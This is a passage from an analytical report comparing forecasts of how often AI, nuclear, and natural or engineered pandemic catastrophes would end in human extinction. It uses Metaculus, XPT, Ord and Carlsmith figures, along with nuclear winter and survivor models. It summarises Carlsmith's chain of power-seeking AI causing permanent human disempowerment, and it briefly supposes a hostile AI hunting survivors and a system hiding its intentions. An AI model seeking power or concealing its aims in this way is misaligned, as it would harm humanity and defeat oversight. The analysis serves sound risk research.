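AI's forecast share of all catastrophes fell from 35% in September 2024, with 368 forecasters, to 25% on Tamay's latest available page, from 2026, with 468. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the lower ratio, that people now picture milder AI catastrophes. As AI spreads into power grids, weapons and laboratories, more disasters that kill a tenth of humanity but leave most people alive could count as AI failures. That would lower the ratio, but it should also have raised AI's share.

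The lower ratio at least fits better with users' other answers. In July 2025 the community put at 10% the chance that a catastrophe from any cause would lead to near extinction. The September 2024 answers imply that AI alone would produce near extinction in 23% of all catastrophes (35% times 65%), more than twice that total. With the later figures, AI contributes 7.5% (25% times 30%). Tamay's respondents attributed 26% of all catastrophes to nuclear war, which adds about 1.3% and leaves about 1.2% for all other causes.

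*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025; updated April 2026) reports that Metaculus forecasts from March 2026 implied a 5% chance of extinction or near extinction by 2100, of which about 3 percentage points came from AI. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance to a catastrophe of any kind. With AI's share at 25%, the probability of an AI catastrophe is about 9%, and dividing 3% by 9% gives a ratio of about a third. The 3% probably comes from the same series of questions, so this isn't independent evidence, but it suggests that the ratio hadn't returned to its old level by the spring of 2026.

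### From near extinction to extinction

Near extinction can leave 400 million people alive, so these Metaculus ratios are upper limits on the ratio for extinction. A 2022 analysis tried to estimate the ratio for extinction by combining the community's forecasts with Rodriguez's estimates of how likely the survivors of a collapse would be to die out. It assumed that all population losses between 95% and 100% were equally likely. It put the chance that near extinction would become extinction at 25% if neither infrastructure nor the climate had suffered major damage, 37% if one of them had, and 55% if both had. The analysis assumed that a pandemic would damage neither and that a nuclear war would always damage at least one, with AI somewhere in between.

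| Danger | Catastrophe | Near extinction | Extinction | Near-extinction ratio | Extinction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.6% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 75% | 29% |
| Nuclear war | 9.6% | 0.38% | 0.25% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic biology | 9.6% | 0.86% | 0.22% | 9% | 2.3% |

The forecasts of the time happened to give the three catastrophes equal probability, so their ranking by extinction risk depends only on the ratio. The conversion lowers AI's ratio by more than half and nuclear war's by about a third, which leaves AI's about eleven times as high as nuclear war's. It also makes the ratios for pandemics and nuclear war equal, because survivors of a pandemic would still have working infrastructure.

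Both assumptions are open to doubt. Rodriguez's estimates are for survivors no longer threatened by the original disaster. That fits nuclear war and perhaps a pandemic, but a hostile AI might still be trying to kill them, so the conversion may be too low for AI. It is probably too high for nuclear war, where it implies that 43% of near extinctions would become complete. The Metaculus forecasts for a war with more than 1,000 detonations (37% for a population below 400 million, 4% for extinction) imply that only about 11% would do so within fifty years.

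For all causes together, the community prediction on Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* was 1% when the question reached 1,285 forecasters. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, Dickens (2025) notes that it was 0.3% by July 2025, far below the 3.66% and 12.16% chances of near extinction he had found in the Ragnarök series using two methods of combining forecasts. He took this as a contradiction. A commenter replied that the latest figures were 0.5% for extinction and 3.5% for near extinction, and that these are consistent if near extinction has a 14% chance of becoming complete.

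In the March 2026 figures, AI accounts for about 60% of the near-extinction risk, or about 2.1 of the 3.5 percentage points. Even if the whole 0.5% chance of extinction came from AI, at most 24% of near extinctions from AI would be complete. Multiplying that by a near-extinction ratio of 30% to 45% gives an extinction ratio for AI of at most 7% to 11%, lower than the XPT superforecasters' 18%. The same arithmetic gives about 0.5% for nuclear war (5% times one in nine), so the gap between AI and nuclear war remains. The calculation mixes different users and dates, and forecasters have poor incentives on the extinction question, so the results are less precise than they look.

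### Estimates by individuals

Some of the best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Aird (2020), in a database of published estimates, gives Ord's chances of existential catastrophe by 2120 as about one in 10 from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in 10,000 from natural pandemics. Ord considers AI about 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. He doesn't estimate the chances of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, so calculating a ratio requires taking those estimates from another source.

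The table divides Ord's figures separately by the medians of the XPT superforecasters, the XPT domain experts and, for a billion deaths, the 2008 survey.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | With superforecasters' medians | With domain experts' medians | With the 2008 medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 470% | 83% | 200% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 420% | 110% | 33% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1% |
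| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the figures for AI and engineered pandemics exceed 100%, which is impossible for a share, because Ord gives existential catastrophe a higher probability than the other forecasters give a catastrophe of any size. His estimates also cover twenty more years than theirs and include a permanent loss of human control that might kill nobody. Dividing by their estimates therefore gives little indication of how he thinks an AI catastrophe would end. Ord wrote that his numbers should only "show the right order of magnitude".

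For nuclear war the borrowed ratio varies less, from 1% to 2.5%, because all three groups think a nuclear catastrophe is much more likely than Ord thinks an existential one is. Suppose Ord agrees with the superforecasters that a nuclear catastrophe has a 4% chance, which makes his nuclear ratio 2.5%. His ratio for AI is 10% divided by the chance of an AI catastrophe. Since that chance can't exceed 100%, the ratio is at least 10%, or at least four times the nuclear one. If he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, the ratio would be 50%, twenty times the nuclear one. Anyone who accepts Ord's figures and gives nuclear catastrophe a chance above 1% must therefore give AI a higher ratio than nuclear war.

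At least one estimate of this kind is more pessimistic about the aftermath of nuclear war. Aird interprets a 2016 estimate by Peter McIntyre as a 2% to 20% chance of a significant nuclear war, multiplied by a 30% reduction in humanity's future potential if it happens. The 30% would include the harm from a war that billions survived but that left civilisation permanently somewhat worse. Aird also warns that the people in his database had often seen one another's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made them independently.

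The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave both levels for AI in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. He multiplied six probabilities for the period to 2070:

- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically;
- 80% that people have strong incentives to build them;
- 40% that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones which do;
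- 65% that some of the systems then seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage;
- 40% that this grows until humanity has permanently lost power;
- 95% that such a loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened. The first four multiply to about 14%, the chance of a high-impact failure, and all six multiply to about 5%, the chance of an existential catastrophe. The ratio is the product of the last two probabilities, 38%. It doesn't depend on the first four, so a reader who thinks advanced AI is much nearer than Carlsmith thought in 2021 could still accept his ratio.

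Carlsmith's thresholds for catastrophe and existential catastrophe both differ from the usual ones, which are the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction. His high-impact failures are those costing at least a trillion dollars, about 1% of the world's annual output, and an AI failure could cost that much without killing anyone. If only half of these failures killed a tenth of humanity, and that half included all the existential ones, 76% of catastrophes would be existential. Humanity could also survive an existential catastrophe but lose power permanently. If that happened in half of his existential catastrophes, and each still killed a tenth of humanity, the extinction ratio would fall back to 38%. His chain of estimates doesn't show which correction is larger, and he gave no comparable chain for pandemics or nuclear war.

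### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Few recent forecasts cover both catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute has kept asking about catastrophes, but mostly not about extinction. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. That threshold is about an eightieth of the deaths in a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, so a matching extinction forecast would give a much lower ratio than the XPT's.

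In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, using the same definition of catastrophe as the XPT. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The institute published no extinction forecasts alongside these, so a ratio can't be calculated from them.

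The ratio is probably higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, because an AI that surpasses people at everything should be better able to kill the last survivors than a capable assistant. Applying the XPT experts' ratio of 25% to both scenarios gives a chance of extinction of 0.5% in the slow one and 2.5% in the rapid one, but 25% is probably too high for the slow scenario, too low for the rapid one, or both. Some panellists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before an AI catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. Those measures would lower the chance of catastrophe, and could raise the ratio if they worked better against accidents than against a system that hid its intentions.

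The Forecasting Research Institute used the panel's forecasts to calculate AI's share of total catastrophe risk. It divided each respondent's forecast for an AI catastrophe by their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median. The median share among experts was 67% under rapid AI progress and about 30% under slow progress. Calculating each respondent's extinction-to-catastrophe ratio in the same way would avoid the problem of dividing one group median by another.

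Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The University of Queensland (2026) describes five levels of harm in the study, the highest of which begins at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were more than 10% likely to reach that level if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. An extinction ratio can't be calculated from these results because the top level includes both disasters that kill a million people and those that kill everyone.

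Surveys about extinction lack an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that most people would survive, so they don't imply a ratio. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave an average estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI before the event. It compares this with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Neither group's answers separate death from disempowerment. A researcher who answered 5% might think a catastrophe is very unlikely, or might expect several and think humanity would survive nearly all of them.

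## Why is nuclear war expected to leave survivors?

The XPT and Metaculus forecasts imply that only a few per cent of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. Extinction would require the explosions, cold, famine and breakdown of society to together kill almost everyone in every inhabited region, and the last scattered groups to then die out.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, XPT forecasters expected some people to survive because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and because some people live in places nobody is likely to bomb, such as the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands. They also doubted the models of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. One team also named Madagascar, New Zealand and the highlands of Papua New Guinea as refuges, and pointed out that about 5,000 people, the XPT's extinction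 threshold, live in Antarctica in summer. Ten of 161 forecasters, four of them experts, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero.

Some of these arguments depend on the forecast's deadline. One team wrote that even if a war eventually doomed humanity, existing resources would keep at least 5,000 people alive for the 78 years to 2100.

### The explosions

The world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia own almost nine-tenths of them. In 2022, climate, crop and fishery scientists modelled a war in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe. In the model, the explosions killed 360 million people, about 5% of the world's population. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it is only half the death toll that this report counts as a catastrophe.

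The nuclear powers don't have enough weapons to kill everyone with explosions alone, which would require attacking neutral countries, farmland and islands as well as each other. One 2023 estimate puts the largest area any country could destroy in a first strike at about 65,000 square kilometres, less than the area of Portugal. Fallout reaches further but kills fewer people. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon estimates that explosions in populated areas would kill up to ten times as many people as fallout, according to the abstract of the CISAC lecture *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Rodriguez expects radiation to raise the death toll for years, but not to kill everyone or to reduce fertility enough to threaten extinction.

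### Soot, cold and famine

Most deaths in the 2022 models come from hunger. Burning cities and industrial areas send soot into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight heats it and lifts it higher. Rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years and spread around the world. It blocks sunlight, which cools the land and reduces rainfall.

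The table gives results for six wars. The first five are between India and Pakistan, with warheads of 15 to 100 kilotons, and the last is the 4,400-warhead war. The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food, eat half the grain they normally feed to animals, and give as many people as possible just enough to live on. The last column shows the sum of the two death tolls divided by the 6.7 billion people in the model. This sum may count some people twice.

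| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed by explosions | Without food by end of year 2 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 15% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 23% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 33% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 40% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 85% |

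These figures help explain the low ratio for nuclear war. A regional war with 250 warheads passes the 10% threshold, but at least five out of six people survive. If such wars make up a large share of nuclear catastrophes, the ratio must be low even if the largest wars are very dangerous. In the worst of the six wars, about a billion people are still alive after two years, more than twice the 400 million in the Metaculus definition of near extinction.

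For famine to kill everyone, food production would have to fail even in the regions that the cold affects least. In the largest war, temperatures over the world's farmland fall by almost 15°C at the worst point, and global crop production falls by about 90% three to four years after the war. The United States, Russia and China lose about 99% of their food calories by the second year, while India keeps about a third. Australia's combined production of major crops and sea fish rises by 24% because its wheat grows well in the cooler weather, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. Australia's population alone is more than 5,000 times the XPT's extinction threshold.

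Survival also depends on how people share food. If everyone shared it equally after the largest war, ate all the crops now used as feed and wasted nothing, each person would get about 1,080 kilocalories a day. A resting body uses slightly more than that, so everyone would starve if the shortage lasted. Unequal sharing would leave billions dead but make extinction less likely.

The Australian result depends on one climate model and one crop model, and particularly on how spring wheat responds. The models leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts, the loss of pollinators, and crop damage from ultraviolet light, which would increase as soot and nitrogen oxides destroyed ozone. They also leave out most ways of adapting, such as greenhouses, hardier crops, seaweed and food that needs little or no light. Ultraviolet light would also harm people directly. *Impacts of Nuclear War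 on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia over as much as a century. This harm would be serious, but it could not kill all the survivors.

### Doubts about nuclear winter

The biggest scientific disagreement is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that in 2019 another team of modellers predicted less soot and a less severe outcome. Two independent estimates of the soot from a given explosive yield differ by a factor of almost 70, which could be the difference between a global famine and a poor harvest.

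The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the evidence requested by the US Congress, covers each step from the explosions to the effects on society. It concludes that uncertainty accumulates at every step, with some of the largest gaps in knowledge about fires and human behaviour. Modern cities may burn differently from the wooden ones of the 1940s, and nobody knows how rubble burns or how much soot rain would remove. The reviewers did no modelling of their own and left out fallout. They criticised many earlier studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads. Their own scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the worst war in the table.

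Toon, who worked on the 2022 models, is more worried. He thinks that environmental damage and social breakdown together could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet". He compares a nuclear war with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, after which about 75% of known species died out, though he calls the impact more extreme. By one estimate, the impact put about 15 billion tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, a hundred times as much as the worst war in the table. But Luke Oman, who co-wrote an influential 2007 model of nuclear winter, once guessed that the chance of 150 million tonnes of soot causing human extinction was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

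The United Nations' Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War may provide new evidence. It is helping to update the scientific assessment, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organisation that works on nuclear disarmament. Toon complains that no US federal agency has started the research that the National Academies recommended.

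XPT forecasters disagreed just as widely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would cause one at all. Some also suspected that researchers had exaggerated the danger to promote arms control. One team observed that many of these researchers had campaigned for arms control, but that they might have done so because their results alarmed them.

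Doubts about nuclear winter lower the chance of catastrophe as well as extinction, so they don't necessarily lower the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio. If a forecaster thinks the famine models have a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise expects no famine, both outcomes become half as likely as the models imply, because the explosions alone don't kill 10% of humanity in any of the six wars. The ratio therefore doesn't change. It falls if the forecaster doubts the worst winters more than the milder ones. Someone who expects the largest war to produce 37 million tonnes of soot instead of 150 million would still predict a catastrophe that kills about a third of humanity, but would have much less reason to fear extinction.

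### Could the survivors recover?

Social collapse could kill many people whom the famine models count as survivors. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, argues that even a limited war could cause food, water, power and financial systems to fail far from the explosions, when people most needed their governments. This would cause extinction only if people everywhere failed to feed themselves without modern systems, including people who already feed themselves that way.

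Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. Even if a disaster cut most of them off from their land or supplies, she thinks more than 50 million people would very likely have the knowledge, skills and resources to survive without global infrastructure. That estimate assumes a normal climate. As counterevidence, she cites expeditions such as Franklin's in the Arctic, whose well-equipped members died because they lacked the skills of the local Inuit. Most city dwellers would be in a similar position, but she expects leftover food and supplies to keep a smaller number of survivors alive for between a year and a decade, which would give them some time to learn.

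She describes three disasters of increasing severity and judges how likely each would be to cause extinction within about a generation.

- Half of humanity dies, but buildings, machines and the climate are undamaged. Even if civilisation then collapsed, she expects tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely, and calls extinction "exceedingly unlikely".
- A disaster kills 90% of humanity, destroys much of the infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. This leaves 800 million people, of whom she expects hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions to get through the cold years. She calls extinction "very unlikely".
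- A worse winter combined with biological weapons kills 99.99%, which leaves 800,000 people. She expects natural disasters and other shocks to reduce them to tens of thousands, and calls extinction "fairly unlikely".

The second case is the closest to the 4,400-warhead war. In the famine models, 85% of people die, far below her turning point for extinction of 99.999% to 99.9999%. Even a 99.999% death rate would leave only 80,000 survivors, fewer than one for every 10,000 people alive after the largest war in the table.

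Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups with different problems. If each group has a probability f of dying out, and the fates of the n groups are independent, the probability that they all die out is f multiplied by itself n times:

P(extinction) = fⁿ

If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the probability that every group died out would be only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, and with eight groups of a million, it would be 92%. But Rodriguez doesn't find it plausible that a group of a million people would have a 99% chance of leaving no survivors. A group also needs only 100 to 1,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the world.

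The calculation is only as good as its assumption of independence, as she acknowledges. Suppose there is a probability s that some common cause kills every group. The formula then becomes

P(extinction) = s + (1 − s)fⁿ

If s is 2%, the probability of extinction is at least 2%, however many groups there are. That is close to the superforecasters' ratio for nuclear war. A person could therefore accept everything Rodriguez says about separate groups and still defend that ratio if they think there is a 2% chance of something that nobody could survive.

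One way nuclear war might leave no survivors is by causing a winter that lasts much longer than expected. Rodriguez assumes that survivors would have to do without normal farming for a decade at most, and the climate effects in the 2022 models also last about that long. But the National Academies mention that changes in snow and ice could set off "long-lasting ice age conditions". Even this might not kill everyone, since people lived through the last ice age, but they were already skilled hunters and gatherers when it began.

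Rodriguez also worries that she has underestimated later shocks, and that small groups might avoid one another for fear of disease until each was too small to survive. She excludes a second catastrophe and the possibility that humanity stagnates for centuries before dying out. These omissions would make her estimates of extinction risk too low as a guide to whether humanity ever recovers, but they matter less for forecasts that stop at 2100.

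Metaculus users are more pessimistic than the famine models about a very large war, but still expect survivors. They gave a 57% chance that a conflict with more than 1,000 detonations would kill more than 4 billion people within ten years. They also gave a 37% chance of a population below 400 million, a worse outcome than the famine models predict for 4,400 warheads. This suggests that they put considerable weight on social collapse, later wars or a failure to recover. They gave extinction a 4% chance, which is probably higher than they would give for nuclear catastrophes in general, because such a war would be one of the worst.

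### How low could the ratio be?

Even the superforecasters' ratio of 1.9% may be much too high if the evidence for survivors is this strong. In 2024, one analyst put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year until 2050. Combined with the superforecasters' probability of a nuclear catastrophe, this estimate implies a ratio of roughly one in 90 million.

He took the geometric mean of two estimates. For the first, he multiplied three numbers: a 1.3% annual chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.2% chance that this leaves the world with too little food even if people share it and waste none, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage causes extinction. The result is about 1 in 2 billion. For the second, he extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and got 6 in 100 trillion.

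Most of the disagreement is about the one-in-a-million figure, which the analyst chose because mammal species typically last about a million years. A critic objected that this lifespan is an average across all conditions, whereas the calculation needs the risk during a global famine. The critic added that one could use the same reasoning to give humanity a one-in-a-million risk without a war, and conclude that nuclear war adds no danger. The analyst replied that people are normally much safer than other mammals, and that only a famine would make their situation comparable. This defence is weak, because a typical mammal species isn't short of food across its whole range in a typical year.

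Other critics argued that the estimate gives too little weight to the possibility that the model is wrong. If a risk has a 10% chance of being above 0.001% and a 90% chance of being practically zero, they said, the best estimate is at least 0.0001%. The same reasoning applies to the ratio. Giving the superforecasters even a 1% chance of being right implies a ratio of at least 1% of 1.9%, or about one in 5,000. That is thousands of times the analyst's figure, but only a hundredth of the superforecasters' own.

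The analyst answered that his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk for the superforecasters to be right, which he found hard to believe. One critic thought this was entirely possible. When the calculated risk is extremely small, nearly all the real risk can come from mistakes in the calculation. For example, if a program that should print random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, a fault in the program is a far better explanation than chance. Past wars are also a poor guide to a war with thousands of nuclear weapons, since no such war has ever been fought.

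The critics are right that neither war statistics nor the lifespan of mammals can justify a number as small as 6 in a trillion. Their argument doesn't support 1.9% either, because it only sets a minimum, which depends on the weight given to the more pessimistic forecasts. The evidence about food, refuges and separate groups is more useful than either argument, and it makes a ratio well below 1.9% quite reasonable.

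Another participant in the debate agreed that nuclear war poses little direct risk of extinction, and considered Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 too high. But he thought most of the existential risk was indirect, because a war could end international cooperation, lead states to release biological weapons while defences against them were failing, or leave a dictatorship in charge of developing powerful AI. The original analyst asked what evidence there was for hidden biological arsenals and argued that people who worry about these dangers should work on them directly.

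These indirect effects could change the ratio, depending on which deaths forecasters attribute to the war. If a nuclear catastrophe doubled the later risk of extinction from AI, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to the nuclear ratio using the XPT superforecasters' estimate of that risk. It would add three points using the AI experts' estimate, which is more than the superforecasters' entire ratio for nuclear war. A war could also temporarily reduce the risk from AI by destroying the factories that make advanced chips.

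## Why do estimates disagree so much about pandemics that kill everyone?

A pandemic leaves farms, buildings and the climate intact, so its survivors would have an easier time than those of a nuclear war, but it can also spread to places that nobody would bomb. Superforecasters in the XPT expected about one in 80 catastrophes caused by engineered pathogens to end in extinction, while the seven biorisk experts' medians imply about one in three. Clancy gives the experts' median for catastrophe as 4% instead of 3%, which would make their ratio one in four, still about 20 times the superforecasters' ratio.

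The two groups disagreed much less about smaller events. Williams reports that they gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and bioweapon attacks, with thresholds of 1,000 or 100,000 deaths. Perhaps the experts didn't connect these forecasts with their overall estimates, or were thinking of causes of a pandemic that the questions left out, such as the release of a pathogen by an AI system. They may also have agreed with the superforecasters about how often attacks will happen, but not about how deadly the worst ones could be.

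### What limits a pandemic

To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to infect almost everyone and kill almost everyone it infected. One obstacle is that spread slows as fewer people remain to be infected. In the simplest epidemic model, if each infected person at first infects three others, about 6% of the population never catches the disease. Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, about 480 million of the world's 8 billion people would survive. A more contagious disease would leave fewer survivors, but the model assumes that everyone mixes evenly, so it overstates how many people in remote places would be infected.

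Isolation protects people only if they keep the disease out. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) notes that the 1918 influenza reached almost every human community. An island would probably have to close its borders early and keep them closed. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) examines islands as refuges of this kind.

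Some people also survive infection because they are already immune or have rare genetic resistance. The worst population losses that Millett and Snyder-Beattie list were among Native American peoples exposed to European diseases, often several at once and without any immunity. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. A worldwide loss of 98% would leave 160 million people, which is 32,000 times the XPT's extinction threshold.

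People also change their behaviour in response to a pandemic. The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that measures other than drugs and vaccines may have reduced COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. Vaccines followed within a year. A much deadlier disease could disrupt the laboratories and factories that make vaccines, but it would also give people a stronger reason to avoid one another.

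### Why natural pandemics have the lowest ratio

The superforecasters' ratio for natural pathogens is only 0.2%. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and a pathogen that quickly kills its host often has less time to reach the next one. This trade-off has exceptions, but it makes it unlikely that a disease will evolve to be both extremely contagious and almost always fatal.

The fossil record gives a rough upper limit on the share of natural pandemics that could end in extinction. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that humanity and similar species have lasted too long for the natural extinction risk to exceed 0.1% per century. If natural pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity happen once in a thousand years (about a 10% chance per century), at most one in 100 of them could end in extinction, even if they caused all the natural extinction risk. The superforecasters' ratio is well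 below that limit.

Disease has also very rarely driven other mammals extinct. Thorstad counts one confirmed case, a rat on Christmas Island that disappeared around 1900. Wyatt and colleagues linked its extinction to a parasite that arrived with black rats and their fleas (*Historical mammal extinction on Christmas Island*, 2008). The species lived only on that small island, so it had no distant population to survive the disease.

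The past may be a poor guide to a world with air travel and large cities. Ord concedes that such changes weaken the fossil argument, although modern medicine reduces the risk. XPT participants apparently thought medicine mattered more than the changes that raise the risk. Several teams calculated from history that a pathogen had a 20% to 24% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, but the median forecasts for natural pathogens were 3.62% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts.

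### How an engineered pathogen could be different

No known disease combines extreme contagiousness, near-certain death, worldwide reach and resistance to treatment, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that each has occurred separately. Untreated rabies, for example, kills almost everyone who develops it, and chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population. Evolution does little to bring these traits together, but a person might combine them deliberately and also try to defeat the available medical defences.

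The two researchers built this difference into their estimates. They assumed that raising health systems to minimum international standards would reduce the harm from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, but the risk of extinction by only 1%. If the risk of catastrophe also fell by 20%, better health care would make both outcomes less likely but raise the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio by about a quarter.

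The ratio also depends on why people make the pathogen. Many XPT forecasters saw little strategic value in biological weapons, partly because they are so hard to aim. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that a state had ever tried to build a biological weapon capable of ending humanity, although they thought a state might want one as a deterrent. An accident or a badly planned attack could kill a tenth of humanity without anyone having tried to reach the last survivors. Write q for the share of engineered catastrophes caused by agents meant to kill everyone, k for the share of those that succeed, and r for the ratio among all the others. Then

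ratio = q × k + (1 − q) × r.

With invented values of 40% for q, 80% for k and 1% for r, the ratio is 33%, about the same as the experts'. Lowering q to 2% and k to 20% gives 1.4%, close to the superforecasters' ratio. Neither group published its values for q and k, but a ratio as high as the experts' is possible only if a fairly large share of engineered catastrophes are designed to kill everyone, or if ordinary engineered pandemics are far deadlier than the limits above suggest.

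### Estimates from historical data

Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave three estimates of the risk of extinction from biological weapons and accidents. The first was the 2% median for engineered pandemics from the 2008 Oxford survey, which they considered subjective and unreliable.

For the second, they started with a risk assessment of research on potential pandemic pathogens, which put the annual chance that an accident in the United States would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gave 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, which gives an annual risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

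They called the one-in-10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" but thought it conservative. It isn't an extinction-to-catastrophe ratio, because most of these pandemics would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. Assuming the pandemics that killed at least a tenth included every existential catastrophe, the ratio would be 1% if one in 100 pandemics were that deadly and 0.1% if one in ten were.

The third estimate used a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event less likely by the same factor. Earlier research had found such patterns in deaths from terrorism and war. For attacks with biological and chemical weapons, the probability that an attack kills more than x people is roughly

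P(deaths > x) = x^(−0.5).

An attack that kills more than 1,000 people is therefore about 30 times less likely than one that kills a single person. An attack has about a 0.0014% chance of killing more than 5 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an event with more than 5 billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction, for example because society broke down. That gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

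For wars, they used an exponent of 0.41 and assumed a new war every two years. They attributed 10% of wars with more than 5 billion deaths to biological weapons, and again assumed that 10% of those would end in extinction. This gave an annual extinction risk of about 0.5 in a million.

They didn't calculate a ratio, but their formulas also give the probability of more than 800 million deaths, a tenth of today's population.

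| | Terrorism | War |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an event kills more than 800 million | 0.0035% | 0.022% |
| Chance that it kills more than 5 billion | 0.0014% | 0.011% |
| Share of catastrophes that kill more than 5 billion | 40% | 47% |
| Extinction-to-catastrophe ratio | 4% | 4.7% |

The power law determines the third row, and the last row is a tenth of it because 10% of events with more than 5 billion deaths are assumed to lead to extinction. If 1% did, the ratios would be about 0.4% and 0.5%. If half did, they would be about 20% and 24%. Historical data can't be used to choose between these assumptions, since no event has killed close to 5 billion people. Five billion deaths in 2017 would have left about 2.5 billion people alive, and Rodriguez considered extinction very unlikely even after disasters with far fewer survivors. But the 10% also has to cover events that kill nearly everyone.

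Adding the two annual risks and multiplying by the 78 years from the XPT to 2100 gives about 0.015%, close to the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens and far below the experts' 1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought historical models left out the main future danger, technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons, so they would probably not take this as support for the superforecasters.

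### Forecasts at several levels of severity

Clancy's tables also make it possible to test the XPT forecasts against a power law, because they include probabilities for pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity, more than 10%, and everyone. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 4% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 and a 0.85% chance of killing more than 10%, so a tenfold increase in severity divided the probability by 4.7. Under a power law, the next tenfold increase, from 10% to 100%, would divide it by 4.7 again, making the chance of extinction 0.18%, but the superforecasters put it at 0.01%.

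| Pathogens and forecasters | More than 1% dead | More than 10% dead | Extinction by power law | Extinction forecast | Power law divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 4% | 0.85% | 0.18% | 0.01% | 18 |
| Engineered, biorisk experts | 10.25% | 4% | 1.6% | 1% | 1.6 |
| Natural, superforecasters | 3.62% | 1% | 0.28% | 0.0018% | 150 |
| Natural, biorisk experts | 8.14% | 1.5% | 0.28% | 0.01% | 28 |

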